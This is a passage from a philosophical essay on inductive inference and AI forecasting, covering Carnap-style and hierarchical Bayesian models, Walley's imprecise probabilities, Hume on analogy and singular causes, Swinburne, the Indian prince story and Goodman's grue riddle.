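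Partial exchangeability also clarifies the fourth step of the collapse argument, which treats novelty as a reason to reject every past case. If being new is enough to make a case unrelated to earlier ones, then each loaf of bread is its own type, with its own unrelated chance of being nourishing. If a person knows nothing about these chances and estimates each at 1/2, every sequence of nourishing and poisonous loaves has the same probability, which is the assignment that prevents all learning. A person who treats AI as a separate type but keeps loaves together can still learn about bread from past loaves and about AI from past cases of AI.

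### How much weight earlier technologies deserve

Most forecasts about AI concern quantities rather than successes and failures, and a two-level model can handle these. Suppose, with invented numbers, that earlier technologies raised productivity in the industries that adopted them by an average of 2 percent a year. Their effects varied around that average with a variance of *V*. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so a large *V* means that technologies differ greatly.) A new technology has been tried in four industries, with an average gain of 6 percent. Each of the four observations has a variance of 1 around the technology's true effect, so their average has a variance of 1/4.

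If all the variation follows bell curves, the best estimate of the new technology's effect is a weighted average of 2 and 6. The weight on the earlier technologies is

0.25 / (0.25 + *V*),

and the new technology's own observations get the rest. The last two columns of the table give ranges that have a 95 percent chance of containing the true effect, in percent a year.

| *V* | Weight on earlier technologies | Best estimate | Range with four observations | Range with no observations |
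|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 4.0 | 3.3 to 4.7 | 1.0 to 3.0 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 5.8 | 4.8 to 6.7 | −1.9 to 5.9 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 6.0 | 5.0 to 7.0 | −17.6 to 21.6 |
| *V* → ∞ | 0 | 6.0 | 5.0 to 7.0 | no limit |

The bottom row represents a forecaster who rejects every earlier technology. With four observations of the new technology, their range is two percentage points wide, only 0.6 points wider than that of someone who thinks technologies are much alike. They can still make predictions, without being pulled towards an average that may be irrelevant. Dropping precedents from other domains is therefore very different from inductive skepticism.

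If the new technology has no record of its own, however, its predicted effect depends entirely on the earlier technologies, and the range of that prediction grows without bound as *V* does. In the limit, the forecaster can predict nothing about the new technology, so the local conclusion of the collapse argument holds.

The column AI belongs in depends on the forecast. Existing AI systems provide plenty of observations for predicting how next year's models will do on familiar tasks. For a system far more capable than its makers, existing systems are also precedents, and the forecaster has to choose another variance for how much future AI might differ from present AI. The most radical position, that AI resembles nothing observed so far, makes that variance infinite as well. The four observations then count for nothing, as the steam engine does, and the forecaster has nothing left to use.

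### Refusing to choose a probability

One objection to all these models is that they require a definite starting probability, and nobody has one for AI. Theories of imprecise probability meet this objection by representing a person's opinion as a set of probability assignments. The person's estimate is then the range of answers that the set gives.

The obvious way to represent complete ignorance is to include as many assignments as possible. Consider all the starting opinions that statisticians call Beta distributions. Each works like an imaginary record of *a* successes and *b* failures, where *a* and *b* can be any positive numbers. After ten real successes, it gives the next one a probability of

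(*a* + 10) / (*a* + *b* + 10).

With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1, this probability is Laplace's 11/12. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 1,000, it is about 0.01, and with the two numbers reversed it is over 0.99. Since the set has no limit on either number, the probabilities still range from just above 0 to just below 1, as they did before the first trial. Even a million successes would not change that range, because the set always includes values of *b* large enough to keep the probability close to 0.

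The statistician Peter Walley proposed a model that avoids this problem. It fixes the total size of the imaginary record, *a* + *b*, at *s*, but leaves open how the record divides between successes and failures. With *s* = 2, the probability of success still ranges from 0 to 1 before any trial, so the forecaster begins with no view about how likely success is. After ten successes and no failures, the range narrows to between 10/12 and 12/12, or 0.83 to 1. After only four successes, it would be 0.67 to 1.

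Both forecasters begin with the same range, but only Walley's learns from evidence. So a person can admit to having no idea what AI will do and still learn from precedents, or from tests of AI systems if they think the precedents are irrelevant. They fail to learn only if they also refuse to set any limit on how strongly a reasonable opinion can resist evidence. If they apply that policy to everything, they will learn nothing about bread either. In this respect the policy is more dangerous than an infinite *V*, which stops them from using earlier technologies to learn about AI but still lets them learn about each technology from its own evidence.

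### Where the numbers come from

None of these calculations determines the right value of *k*, *V* or *s*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, Carnap at one point compared an inductive method to a tool, like a saw or a car, that a person could replace if it served them badly. He later preferred to choose a method on more general theoretical grounds. Zabell thinks that equal probabilities can only come from someone's judgment that the cases are equally probable. Henderson suggests that empirical assumptions may enter an inductive inference through the starting probabilities. If so, two people who disagree about AI precedents can both follow the rules of probability and never agree.

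The answer also depends on how the forecaster divides up the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, success and failure, Laplace's rule puts the chance of another success after ten successes and no failures at 11/12. If the forecaster splits failure into stagnation and catastrophe and treats the three outcomes alike, the general form of the rule gives 11/13. Before any trials, the chance of success is 1/2 with two outcomes and 1/3 with three. Norton argues that preferring one way of dividing up the possibilities adds information that deductive logic cannot supply. The formulas also do not settle which similarities between cases matter, the problem Goodman raised with "grue".

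Estimating *V* for AI from how much the effects of steam power, electricity and computing differed requires assuming that AI differs from those technologies about as much as they differ from one another. This still assumes a resemblance between AI and past technologies, at a higher level, and people who call AI unprecedented are likely to reject that assumption. They may say that the earlier technologies were all tools and that AI is an agent, so the variation among tools is no guide to how much AI will differ from them.

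Evidence can sometimes settle the choice of *V*. In the productivity example, the new technology's observed average was four percentage points above the earlier one. If *V* were 0.25, that gap would be more than five standard deviations from what the model predicts, which is strong evidence against treating the technologies as closely alike. If *V* were 4, the gap would be slightly under two standard deviations, which is unusual but not extraordinary. The four observations would then have shown that the person who rejected the precedents was largely right. But nobody can make this check for questions on which AI has no record yet, such as how an economy run by systems more capable than people would grow. A forecaster has to defend their choice of *V* on those questions by arguing about how AI and the earlier cases are alike.

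## Whether all inductive inference is reasoning by analogy

Arguing about how AI and earlier cases are alike sounds like reasoning by analogy, which critics of AI precedents such as Yudkowsky mostly refuse to do. The collapse argument needs its targets to hold something much stronger, that AI resembles nothing observed in any respect that matters for prediction. A defender of the argument could try to get from the refusal to the denial like this:

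1. All inductive inference is reasoning by analogy.
2. The critic rejects all analogies about AI.
3. So the critic rejects all inductive inference about AI.

Several well-known philosophers have held views close to the first premise.

### The case for treating induction as analogy

In *Of the Reason of Animals*, a section of the *Enquiry*, Hume writes that all our reasoning about matters of fact rests on "a species of Analogy". We expect a cause to have the same effects as similar causes have had before. If the causes are entirely similar, he calls the analogy perfect. For example, nobody who sees a piece of iron doubts that it will be heavy and hold together. If the causes are less similar, the inference is weaker but keeps some force. An anatomist who has proved that blood circulates in a frog or a fish, for instance, can strongly presume that it circulates in every animal. On this view,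 an inference from the steam engine to AI is the same kind of inference as one from one piece of iron to the next, but weaker because the cases are less similar.

But Hume also used "analogy" more narrowly. In a note to the same section, he lists nine reasons why some people reason better than others. One is that they are quicker to suggest analogies "when we reason from analogies". Others are that they observe more closely, or are better at separating the circumstance an effect depends on from irrelevant ones. In the note, analogy seems to be one of several ways of reasoning from experience.

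The English philosopher John Stuart Mill also gave resemblance a central role. In *A System of Logic*, he defines induction as extending what we know about particular cases to all others that "resemble the former in certain assignable respects". He thought that all inference runs from particular cases to particular cases. For example, the Duke of Wellington was still alive when Mill wrote, and Mill's evidence that the Duke would die was that other people had died. In Mill's view, the statement that all men are mortal only records what those deaths entitle us to expect.

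Mill still recommended spelling out the general statement, because doing so exposes weak inferences. A Roman living under Marcus Aurelius might have expected the emperor's son Commodus to rule justly, as other recent emperors had. If the Roman had asked whether *all* emperors were just, he would have thought of Nero and Domitian. Someone who expects people to bring AI under control because they did so with printing could likewise ask whether people have brought every powerful technology under control.

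Mill also distinguished induction from analogy. Both start from things that agree in some properties and conclude that they agree in another. In a full induction, comparing earlier cases has already shown that the shared properties go with the inferred one. In an analogy, nobody has shown this connection, though the shared properties are not known to be irrelevant. A critic could therefore accept Mill's account of induction and still reject analogies about AI for lack of evidence that the properties are connected.

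The American philosopher W. V. Quine traced induction to an inborn sense of similarity. In a passage reprinted in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he suggests that natural selection produced this sense, since it fits nature's regularities well enough for "our primitive inductions and expectations" to succeed reasonably often. He adds that people revise their standards of similarity as they grow up, and that science eventually replaces immediate impressions of similarity with standards based on theory. A whale looks like a fish, for example, but a zoologist who wants to predict how it breathes will group it with mammals. So even if every induction needs some standard of similarity, that standard need not be the one that makes a chatbot seem like a person.

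Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* contrasts Carnap with the economist John Maynard Keynes, who based all induction on analogy. Carnap relied mainly on counting cases and let analogy affect only the starting probabilities, so its influence fades as cases accumulate. Keynes thought another case helps only because it probably differs from the earlier ones in some way, which helps to show that the difference doesn't matter. If two loaves are alike in every relevant circumstance, the second adds nothing to the evidence from the first, but a loaf made with different flour might. So for Keynes, the variety of technological upheavals in a record would matter more than their number.

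### Explanation, sampling and elimination

In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that counting cases never justifies a conclusion on its own. According to *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, he held that when every observed A has been B, we may conclude that all As are Bs only if this best explains what we have observed and we can reject the rival explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on abduction, or inference to an explanation, gives the example of someone who has seen many grey elephants and none of any other colour. They may infer that all elephants are grey because that would best explain what they have seen.

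Harman thought his account also captured background knowledge that a tally of cases leaves out. Someone who learns a fact from a scientific journal relies on the sentence not containing a misprint that makes it false. On Harman's account, the absence of such a misprint is part of the best explanation of why the sentence is there, but it plays no part in an inference that only counts how often the journal has been right.

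Predicting that the next elephant will be grey because all the observed ones were doesn't seem to involve comparing one elephant with another. It does require judging that whatever made the others grey also affects the next one. If the observed elephants had all been rolling in the same grey mud, their colour would tell us nothing about elephants elsewhere. Past experience also affects which explanations seem plausible. Lipton mentions that a trained monkey on snowshoes could have made a set of tracks in the snow. People dismiss this because they know of many humans who wear snowshoes and no monkeys that do. Some philosophers have even argued that, conversely, explanatory inference reduces to induction.

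If Harman is right, people who disagree about AI precedents should be arguing about what explains those precedents. Hanson's record of growth jumps is a reason to expect another if some continuing process produced them all, but only a weak one if they were unrelated accidents, however similar their growth curves look.

Statistical sampling depends even less on comparing individual cases. If an evaluator draws 1,000 tasks at random from a list of 100,000 and an AI system fails 3 percent of them, then by the usual calculation its failure rate on the whole list is probably between about 2 and 4 percent. The tasks can be as different as preparing a tax return and writing a sonnet, because the inference relies on random selection and on the fact that most large random samples resemble the population they come from.

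The evaluator does have to count all the tasks as part of one list, just as a person drawing balls has to count two draws as coming from one urn. They also have to apply the same standard of failure throughout and assume the system will behave on the remaining tasks as it did on the sample. If the developer replaces the system with a new version, the 3 percent applies to the new version only if it is similar enough to the old one, and random sampling cannot show that it is.

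Others have tried to explain analogy as a kind of sampling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on analogy reports Mill's suggestion that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, the chance that they agree in another is nine in ten. In 1956 the economist Roy Harrod developed this idea by treating the known properties of a thing as a random sample of all its properties. The article objects that there is no settled way to count properties, and that the sample isn't random because people who favour an analogy pick out similarities and their opponents pick out differences. Similarly, the speakers who compared AI to a chimpanzee rather than a golden retriever did not choose the animal at random.

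Eliminative inference uses evidence to rule out rival hypotheses. For example, a rat might find its way through a maze by scent, sight or memory. An experimenter can rule out scent by cleaning the maze between trials. If those three are the only possibilities and the experimenter also rules out sight, it follows deductively that the rat is using memory. Here too the experimenter makes judgments of sameness. They assume that cleaning removes scent now as it did before, and they need a further assumption to extend the result to other rats. They also need the list of possibilities to be complete, which is a hard condition to meet when the subject is advanced AI.

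Explanation, sampling and elimination therefore all need some resemblance assumption before they can support predictions about new cases, which fits the first step of the collapse argument. But these inferences compare elephants with elephants, tasks with tasks and rats with rats, and don't require a parallel from a different domain.

### Whether people can think without analogies

The claim that all induction is analogy can also be a claim about psychology. Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander argued in 2013 that analogy is at the core of all thinking. On their view, a person who hears that AI runs on computer chips understands this by drawing on experience of other things that run on chips, which will help in some ways and mislead in others. If they are right, nobody can think about AI or predict what it will do without using analogies.

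The survey *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) uses a narrower definition, in which two situations are analogous when the same system of relations holds in both, even if the things in them are not alike. Electric current in a wire, for example, is analogous to water in a pipe. Even infants can pick out abstract patterns by comparing examples, but people are much worse at recalling a useful analogy than at understanding one that someone shows them.

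In early experiments, people who had studied a set of stories tended to recall the ones that shared surface details with a new problem, and mostly failed to recall the ones that shared its deeper structure. Critics replied that memorizing stories in a laboratory is unlike ordinary life. A 2015 study therefore used popular films that the participants had already seen, such as *Jurassic Park*. The participants read about a new situation with the same underlying structure as a film's and had to think of a persuasive analogy. 70 percent used the film when the situation also resembled it on the surface, and 30 percent used it when the situation did not.

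The precedents for AI that come to mind most easily may be the ones that resemble it only on the surface. But Gentner notes that surface similarity often accompanies deeper similarity in everyday life, and that experts are better than beginners at recalling cases that share only a structure. An inference from an analogy can still be wrong, so people have to check it against what they know about the new case.

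This research cannot show that analogies give people good reasons for their predictions. The philosopher of science Wesley Salmon writes that whether people use a type of inference is "irrelevant to its justifiability". Many gamblers, for example, expect a fair coin to land tails after a run of heads. Even if everyone shared this expectation and could not give it up, the chance of tails would still be one half.

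Conversely, an account of what justifies an inference may be wrong about how people think. A person who sees footprints on a beach concludes that somebody walked there. One philosopher suggests that the observer's mind first scans a vast store of alternatives and unconsciously discards the improbable ones. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* objects that there is no evidence for this. One of the suggested alternatives is that foot-shaped patches of sand decayed radioactively, and someone who has never heard of radioactive decay cannot have considered that.

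Hume's remark about analogy is also largely psychological. It opens a section in which he argues that animals learn from experience by custom rather than by argument. He thinks the same is true of children, most adults, and philosophers in everyday life. If premise 1 means only that human minds work this way, the critic can accept it and still hold that no analogy provides a good reason for a prediction about AI.

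People can also use an analogy to form an idea without using it to predict anything. Pietsch distinguishes conceptual analogies, which help people develop a theory, from predictive ones, such as testing a drug on mice to learn what it will do in humans. Kepler used a conceptual analogy when he supposed that the sun gives off a power that moves the planets and thins out with distance, as light does. Engineers named neural networks after the brain, but they don't expect the networks to need sleep as brains do. A critic can talk about AI in words that began as analogies and still refuse to base forecasts on those analogies.

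### Thin and thick analogy

Much of the dispute comes from using "analogy" in two senses. In the thin sense, an inference is analogical if it relies on any similarity between the predicted case and observed ones. Expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish you is then reasoning by analogy, as is expecting next year's chips to need electricity. Premise 1 is true in this sense, because it means only that every induction needs a resemblance assumption. A critic who rejected all thin analogies about AI could predict nothing about it.

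The thick sense requires a transfer between distinct domains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an analogy as a mapping from a source domain, where the facts are known, to a target domain, which the conclusion is about. For example, an argument from the Industrial Revolution to AI might map factory owners to AI companies and weavers to office workers. People who complain about AI analogies usually mean arguments of this kind. Premise 1 is false in this sense, because inferring from one loaf to another involves no mapping between domains, and neither does estimating a failure rate from a random sample of tasks.

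The encyclopedia quotes Aristotle's remark that an argument from likeness "resembles induction, but is not the same thing", because only induction establishes a general claim. Aristotle also described arguments that do go through a general claim. The Thebans' war against their neighbours the Phocians was an evil for them. If we conclude that it is an evil to fight one's neighbours, it follows that the Athenians should not fight their neighbours the Thebans. We can then apply the general claim to Athens without mentioning the Phocians again. In the same way, someone who refuses to compare AI with steam engines can still apply the laws of physics to data centers, even though the evidence for those laws includes steam engines.

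The argument for collapse therefore uses "analogy" in two senses. Premise 1 is true only in the thin sense, and premise 2 is true of most critics only in the thick sense, so no single sense makes both premises true for those critics.

Defenders of AI analogies can make the same mistake in the other direction, by treating a particular thick analogy as respectable just because every prediction relies on thin ones. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as", said of swans, behaves logically like "is congruent with", said of line segments. If one swan has the same colour as a second, and the second has the same colour as a third, then the first has the same colour as the third, and the same holds for congruent lines. Swans of the same colour are often found in groups, but it would be absurd to conclude that congruent lines are too. Keynes, Hesse and Bartha proposed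 criteria for telling good analogies from bad ones because a shared feature is not enough.

A follower of Hume might object that the senses differ only in degree. Circulation in a frog is evidence about circulation in a fish, and then in a human, and it is hard to say where one domain ends and another begins. This seems right to me, but the argument still fails, because a person can trust inferences between close cases and distrust those between distant ones without naming the exact point where they stop trusting them.

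The vagueness matters more for forecasts about AI systems far more capable than any that exist. If such systems belong to the same domain as present ones, a critic of thick analogies can still use today's test results to predict their behaviour. If they belong to a new domain, inferring from a current chatbot to a superhuman system is itself a thick analogy, and a critic who rejects the steam engine as a precedent because it comes from another domain has to reject the chatbot too.

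## How to predict something that is the only one of its kind

There have been many loaves of bread, but advanced AI might be the first thing of its kind. Hume used the uniqueness of the universe to attack a popular proof of God's existence. If his argument also works for AI, it gives people who reject every precedent about AI what they most need, which is a reason that doesn't also apply to bread.

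### Hume on singular causes

In Section XI of the *Enquiry*, Hume presents the argument as a conversation with a friend. The friend argues that we cannot learn from the order of nature what its creator will do next. Hume objects that people draw similar conclusions all the time. Someone who sees a half-finished building surrounded by bricks and mortar infers that builders have been at work and will soon finish it. Someone who finds one human footprint on a beach infers that the walker left another, which the waves have washed away.

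The friend answers that both inferences draw on long experience of human beings. Without that experience, the mark in the sand would show only that something of that shape had pressed there, and nobody could infer a second mark. We have no such experience of gods. The Deity is "a single being in the universe" who belongs to no species or genus, and we know of him only through what he has made.

Hume argues more generally that we infer one thing from another only after finding that things of the two kinds regularly go together. If an effect were "entirely singular" and belonged to no known kind, he does not see how we could guess its cause. By the same reasoning, we should also be unable to predict the effects of a cause that belonged to no known kind.

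Hume doubted whether any cause could be so singular as to have "no parallel and no similarity" with anything we have observed. AI is a poor candidate for such a cause because people design the chips, write the training code and choose the data, so they know a good deal about AI systems apart from what the systems do.

### Other earths

In Hume's *Dialogues Concerning Natural Religion*, Cleanthes argues that the world resembles a machine, so its cause probably resembles a human designer. The sceptic Philo replies that we infer a builder from a house because we have experience of builders and houses. He says that to infer a designer from the universe, we would need "experience of the origin of worlds", and the universe is "single, individual, without parallel".

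He adds that a part can be a bad guide to the whole, since nobody could learn how a man comes into being by watching a hair grow. Distant comparisons can fail too. People who inferred that sap circulates in plants because blood circulates in animals were wrong.

Cleanthes objects that one could dismiss Copernicus in the same way, by asking whether anyone had seen other earths move. Philo answers that "we have other earths", since the moon and Venus turn on their centres and the planets travel round the sun. He credits Galileo with making these comparisons legitimate. Scholars had taught that the heavens were made of a special, unchanging substance, which blocked any inference from the earth to the sky. Galileo compared the moon with the earth one property at a time and showed that it too was round, dense, uneven on its surface and dark where no light fell on it.

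So Philo accepts conclusions about a thing that is the only one with its name, provided someone has shown that it resembles other things in ways that matter to the conclusion. He accepts that the planets move as the earth does, but sees no reason to think that any inhabitants they have would reason as people do. Someone who wants to predict AI agents from the behaviour of human employees could follow Galileo's example by checking separately whether the two respond alike to instructions, supervision and the prospect of dismissal.

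### Swinburne's reply

In *The Argument from Design*, the philosopher of religion Swinburne (1968) calls the principle behind Philo's objection "obviously wrong". Cosmologists have reached well-tested conclusions about the universe as a whole, and anthropologists about the origins of the human race, though we know of only one of each. In a later restatement, quoted in Secular Frontier's *Swinburne's Cosmological and Teleological Arguments* (2014), he adds that the objection would rule out justified conclusions about the universe's size, age, density and rate of expansion.

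Swinburne says the mistake is to forget that "uniqueness is relative to description". The universe is the only universe we know, but it is also a number of material bodies in empty space, and so is the solar system. Conversely, everything is unique under some description. Tomorrow's loaf, for example, may be the only one a certain baker takes out of a certain oven at six in the morning. If being unique under some description made a thing unpredictable, nobody could predict anything, which is the global conclusion of the collapse argument.

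*Hume's Logical Objection to the Argument From Design* (1992) points out that the objection applies equally to any account of the universe's origin, even a purely materialistic one. Applied to AI, it would rule out hopeful forecasts as well as gloomy ones.

Shared descriptions always exist, as Swinburne says, but many are useless for prediction. AI and the printing press are both human inventions, but so are chess and napalm, so we learn very little about how dangerous something is from knowing that it is an invention. Hume himself made use of how easy such descriptions are to find. He thought strong testimony could make it credible that the whole earth went dark for eight days in 1600, because many analogies make the decay of nature probable. Langtry, in *Hume on Testimony to the Miraculous*, notes that almost any event can be redescribed so that past experience no longer counts uniformly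 against it.

Two of Swinburne's examples show that an inference from a real similarity can succeed or fail. Gases exert pressure on their containers much as billiard balls do when they strike the walls, so physicists inferred that gases consist of particles like very small billiard balls. Nineteenth-century physicists also inferred that an elastic solid, the aether, carried light through space as ordinary solids carry waves. But light turned out to travel so differently from waves in ordinary solids that the aether would have needed many peculiar properties, and physicists concluded that the argument for it was very weak.

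Swinburne concedes that the argument from design depends entirely on the strength of the analogy, which he declines to assess. His cosmological examples are also easier than Philo's case. Astronomers can estimate the density of the universe by observing many stars and galaxies, but these observations don't include other universes beginning. His reply therefore defeats the claim that a thing is unpredictable *because* it is unique, but leaves open which shared descriptions support predictions.

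### The prince who refused to believe in ice

A thing can belong to a familiar kind and still be in conditions that nobody has observed. In Section X of the *Enquiry*, Hume describes an Indian prince who had always lived in a warm climate and refused to believe the first reports of frost. The philosopher John Earman traces the story to John Locke's tale of a king of Siam who heard about ice from a Dutch ambassador. Hume added the prince in 1750. By then, a well-known objection to his case against miracles was that it seemed to require people in hot countries to disbelieve in ice.

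Hume says that the prince "reasoned justly" and that it would naturally take very strong testimony to persuade him. But Hume distinguishes events that are contrary to a person's experience from events that merely fail to conform to it. The people of Sumatra had always seen water stay liquid in their own climate, so their rivers freezing would contradict their experience. They had never seen water in Muscovy, the country around Moscow, in winter, so they "cannot reasonably be positive" about what happens to it there.

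Hume adds that the prince could not have foreseen freezing by extending a trend. Water stays liquid down to its freezing point and then turns solid, so measurements at 30, 20 and 10°C would show no gradual hardening.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly the prince's evidence supports his conclusion that water never hardens. If he starts out thinking there is a 50 percent chance that water never hardens, and a 50 percent chance that it hardens below some temperature, equally likely to be anywhere between −50 and 50°C, then seeing only liquid water at many temperatures down to 15°C rules out every hardening point above 15°C. The chance that water hardens at all falls to about 39 percent. A million more observations in the same range would leave it there, because all the remaining hypotheses imply that water is liquid at those temperatures. Seeing liquid water just once at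 5°C would lower it to about 35 percent.

Laplace's rule of succession would have misled the prince. If he had counted each sighting of liquid water as a trial of the same kind, a million sightings would have made him almost certain that the next water he heard about, in Muscovy, was liquid too. His precedents were sound for the temperatures they covered, but they didn't justify either denying that water freezes at other temperatures or confidently predicting that it does.

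Even in a hot country, he could have seen molten wax and lead harden as they cool, which might have made him less sure that water never does. Langtry points out that someone in his position could also have theoretical evidence that water solidifies in the cold without ever having seen it happen.

According to *The "Indian Prince" in Miracle Arguments of Hume and His Predecessors*, early critics of Hume's treatment of the prince objected that his theory would prevent anyone from inferring a novel fact. Millican (2025), in *Weighing Up Hume's 'Of Miracles'*, agrees that the example suggests we should never accept testimony about surprising new phenomena, which would make scientific advance impossible.

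Earman raises a different worry. He asks why, if the prince would be wrong to generalize because Muscovy is colder than anywhere he has been, the same objection doesn't undermine all induction. Every induction goes from an observed range to an unobserved one, whether of places, times or temperatures. For example, tomorrow is later than any date on which anyone has eaten bread. His question is very close to the fourth step of the collapse argument.

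The best answer is that some ranges matter more than others. The prince knew that heat melts wax, cooks eggs and boils water, so he had reason to suspect that a large change in temperature could affect water in other ways. Nobody has similar evidence that a change of date, by itself, affects bread. Earman observes that we have to discover by induction which circumstances are relevant, so this answer won't satisfy someone who doubts induction altogether. But someone who trusts induction in general can use it to decide how far to extend a particular inference. Earman himself suggests making the inference less risky by requiring that the observed cases come from varied circumstances or represent the whole class.

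### Three ways in which AI could be new

Someone who argues that people will keep control of AI because they have kept control of every earlier technology may be making the mistake the prince would have made by declaring ice impossible. If all those technologies were much less capable than the people who used them, the record does not cover systems that are more capable. But someone who replies that AI will escape control because it lies outside the record has no better evidence, since a new case can still turn out like the old ones. Water at 5°C was also outside the prince's experience, and it stays liquid.

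The prince had one advantage over today's forecasters, because he could question travellers who had seen frozen rivers. Nobody has seen a society with AI systems far more capable than people.

How much a forecaster can learn from the historical record depends on what is new about AI. Sometimes only the whole is new and all its parts are familiar, as with a data center larger than any yet built. The forecaster can then calculate quantities that add up, such as power use, from the parts. If each of a million chips draws one kilowatt, together they will draw a gigawatt, even if nobody has ever run so many in one place.

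Properties that depend on how the parts interact are harder to predict, as Philo's example of the hair suggests. Suppose tests show that an AI agent makes the wrong decision 10 percent of the time, and a company has three such agents check every decision. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong together in 0.1 percent of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure is 10 percent. The company can therefore infer from tests of single agents that all three will be wrong together at most 10 percent of the time, but to predict the actual rate it has to observe the agents together or know how their mistakes are related.

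When one part of something is new, less of the past evidence applies, but only for outcomes that depend on that part. If developers trained AI with a method nobody had used before, records of how earlier AI systems behaved would be a less reliable guide to the new ones, while forecasts of how much power the same chips draw would hardly change. If AI is an agent and earlier technologies were only tools, the steam engine is a poor precedent for whether people will stay in control of AI, but it could still be useful for predicting how long firms take to replace old equipment. Artificial agents may be new, but people and animals are agents too, so a critic who rejects earlier technologies as precedents on these grounds makes it harder to dismiss people and animals as precedents.

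The prince's difficulty was that a familiar variable had taken a value outside the range he had observed. For AI, the variable might be the amount of computation used to train a model, or the length of the tasks a model can complete. The record still supports forecasts close to the observed values, but forecasts become less reliable further away. For example, suppose that some measure of AI's output starts at 1 and doubles every year, reaching 16 after four years. A curve that levels off at 1,000 can fit these figures almost as well, reaching 15.8 after four years. The two curves predict 32 and 31 for the fifth year, but 32,768 and 970 for the fifteenth. A forecaster who cannot tell which curve is right can be fairly confident about the fifth year but should give a very wide range for the fifteenth. If there might also be a threshold, like the freezing point of water, the forecaster has to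 allow for a sudden change that neither curve includes.

A forecast can face all three difficulties at once. An economy run by systems far more capable than people would be a new whole, its most important members might use methods that nobody has invented yet, and their abilities would lie well outside the observed range. Tomorrow's loaf of bread is new only in its date, since its ingredients, their combination and the baking temperature are all familiar. A person who doubts forecasts about such an economy for these reasons can therefore still trust predictions about bread. They can also still predict that the systems will need electricity, because something new in all three ways is still far from "entirely singular".

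## Goodman's riddle and the choice of predicates for AI

Everything new shares some description with something old, so a forecaster has to decide which shared descriptions support predictions. In *Fact, Fiction and Forecast* (1955), the American philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that past cases alone cannot settle this, because the same cases fit descriptions that lead to opposite predictions. A projectible predicate is a description whose past instances support expecting further ones.

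The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the problem of induction repeats two of Goodman's examples. The fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some evidence that all copper does, but the fact that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that the other men there are. Both inferences generalize from a single case and have the same logical form, so something other than form must make the first one better.

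### Grue

Goodman sharpened the problem with the invented word "grue". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green, and also grue because it was examined before 2030. The evidence therefore fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if a miner digs up a new emerald in 2031, it will be green if the first hypothesis is true and blue if the second is.

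No emerald has to change colour for the second hypothesis to be true. The stones already in jewellers' windows would stay green, and those that nobody digs up before 2030 would have been blue all along. (A jeweller would not call a blue stone an emerald, but philosophers ignore this.)

Hume asked why we should expect regularities to continue. Even if we assume they will, Goodman's riddle remains, because the emeralds observed so far fit two regularities that imply different colors starting in 2030.

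Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions a date and that of "green" does not, since which definition needs a date depends on the words we start with. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are examined before 2030 and blue, or not examined before then and green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would need the date to define "green". They would say that a thing is green if it is examined before 2030 and grue, or not examined before then and bleen.

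The lecture notes *Goodman's new riddle of induction* separate two versions of the complaint that "grue" refers to a time. The first would ban words that contain a reference to a time, but "grue" is a single word and contains none. The second would ban words that can be defined by using a time, but that would rule out every word, including "green". People can recognize green without looking at a calendar, but this is a fact about human eyes and does not show that emeralds will stay in the groups our eyes put them in.

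### Entrenchment and inheritance

Goodman's solution relies on the history of our predictions. People project a hypothesis when they adopt it after finding some of its instances true but before checking the rest. A predicate becomes more entrenched each time people project a hypothesis that uses it, or that uses another predicate applying to exactly the same things. People have projected hypotheses about "green" many times and hypotheses about "grue" almost never. When two hypotheses conflict and both fit all the evidence, Goodman tells us to reject the one whose predicates are much less entrenched.

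Goodman's rule excludes any hypothesis that already has a counterexample, however entrenched its predicates are, and it allows an unfamiliar predicate that doesn't conflict with a better entrenched one. Goodman didn't claim to have proved that entrenched predicates will keep working. He thought that rules of inference, including deductive ones, are justified by fitting the inferences people actually make. He admitted that this is circular but called the circle virtuous.

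New predicates have no record of past use in predictions, but they can inherit entrenchment from what Goodman called parent predicates, which apply to whole classes of things. Suppose chemists isolate a new metal. Nobody has made a prediction about it, but "kind of metal" applies to it as well as to copper and iron, and people have often successfully projected the claim that each kind of metal has its own melting point. So after melting one pure sample, the chemists can expect the next to melt at the same temperature.

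An overhypothesis is a claim about classes that supports narrower claims about the members of one class, such as "Each kind of metal has its own melting point." Goodman's example was a stack of bags of marbles. Suppose someone empties several bags and finds that some contain only black marbles and the others only white ones, then draws a single blue marble from a new bag. One marble would normally reveal little about the rest, but the earlier bags support the overhypothesis that every bag in the stack is uniform in colour, so the rest are probably blue. The earlier bags are good evidence for this prediction even though none of them contained a blue marble.

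The problem of choosing between descriptions recurs among overhypotheses, because the earlier bags also fitted another one, that every bag is either all black or all white. Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, point out that a person who had learned only this would not know what to expect when a marble of a new colour appeared.

### Learning which similarities matter

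Kemp and colleagues turned Goodman's bags into a mathematical model with several levels, like the two-level model of productivity but with the amount of variation learned from the data. Let β be the overall share of black marbles in the stack, and let α be a number that is small when each bag tends towards a single colour. After one black marble from a new bag, the chance that the next marble from it is black is

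(1 + *αβ*) / (1 + *α*).

If half of all the marbles are black, the estimate after one black marble is 0.99 for α = 0.02, 0.75 for α = 1 and 0.50 for α = 100. When β is one half, the formula is Carnap's rule with *k* = α/2. Carnap's forecaster had to choose *k*, but this model can estimate it from the earlier bags. Given ten all-white bags and ten all-black ones, the model estimated from one black marble that 99 percent of the marbles in a new bag were black. A version that could not learn α estimated 75 percent, the same as it would have without the other bags.

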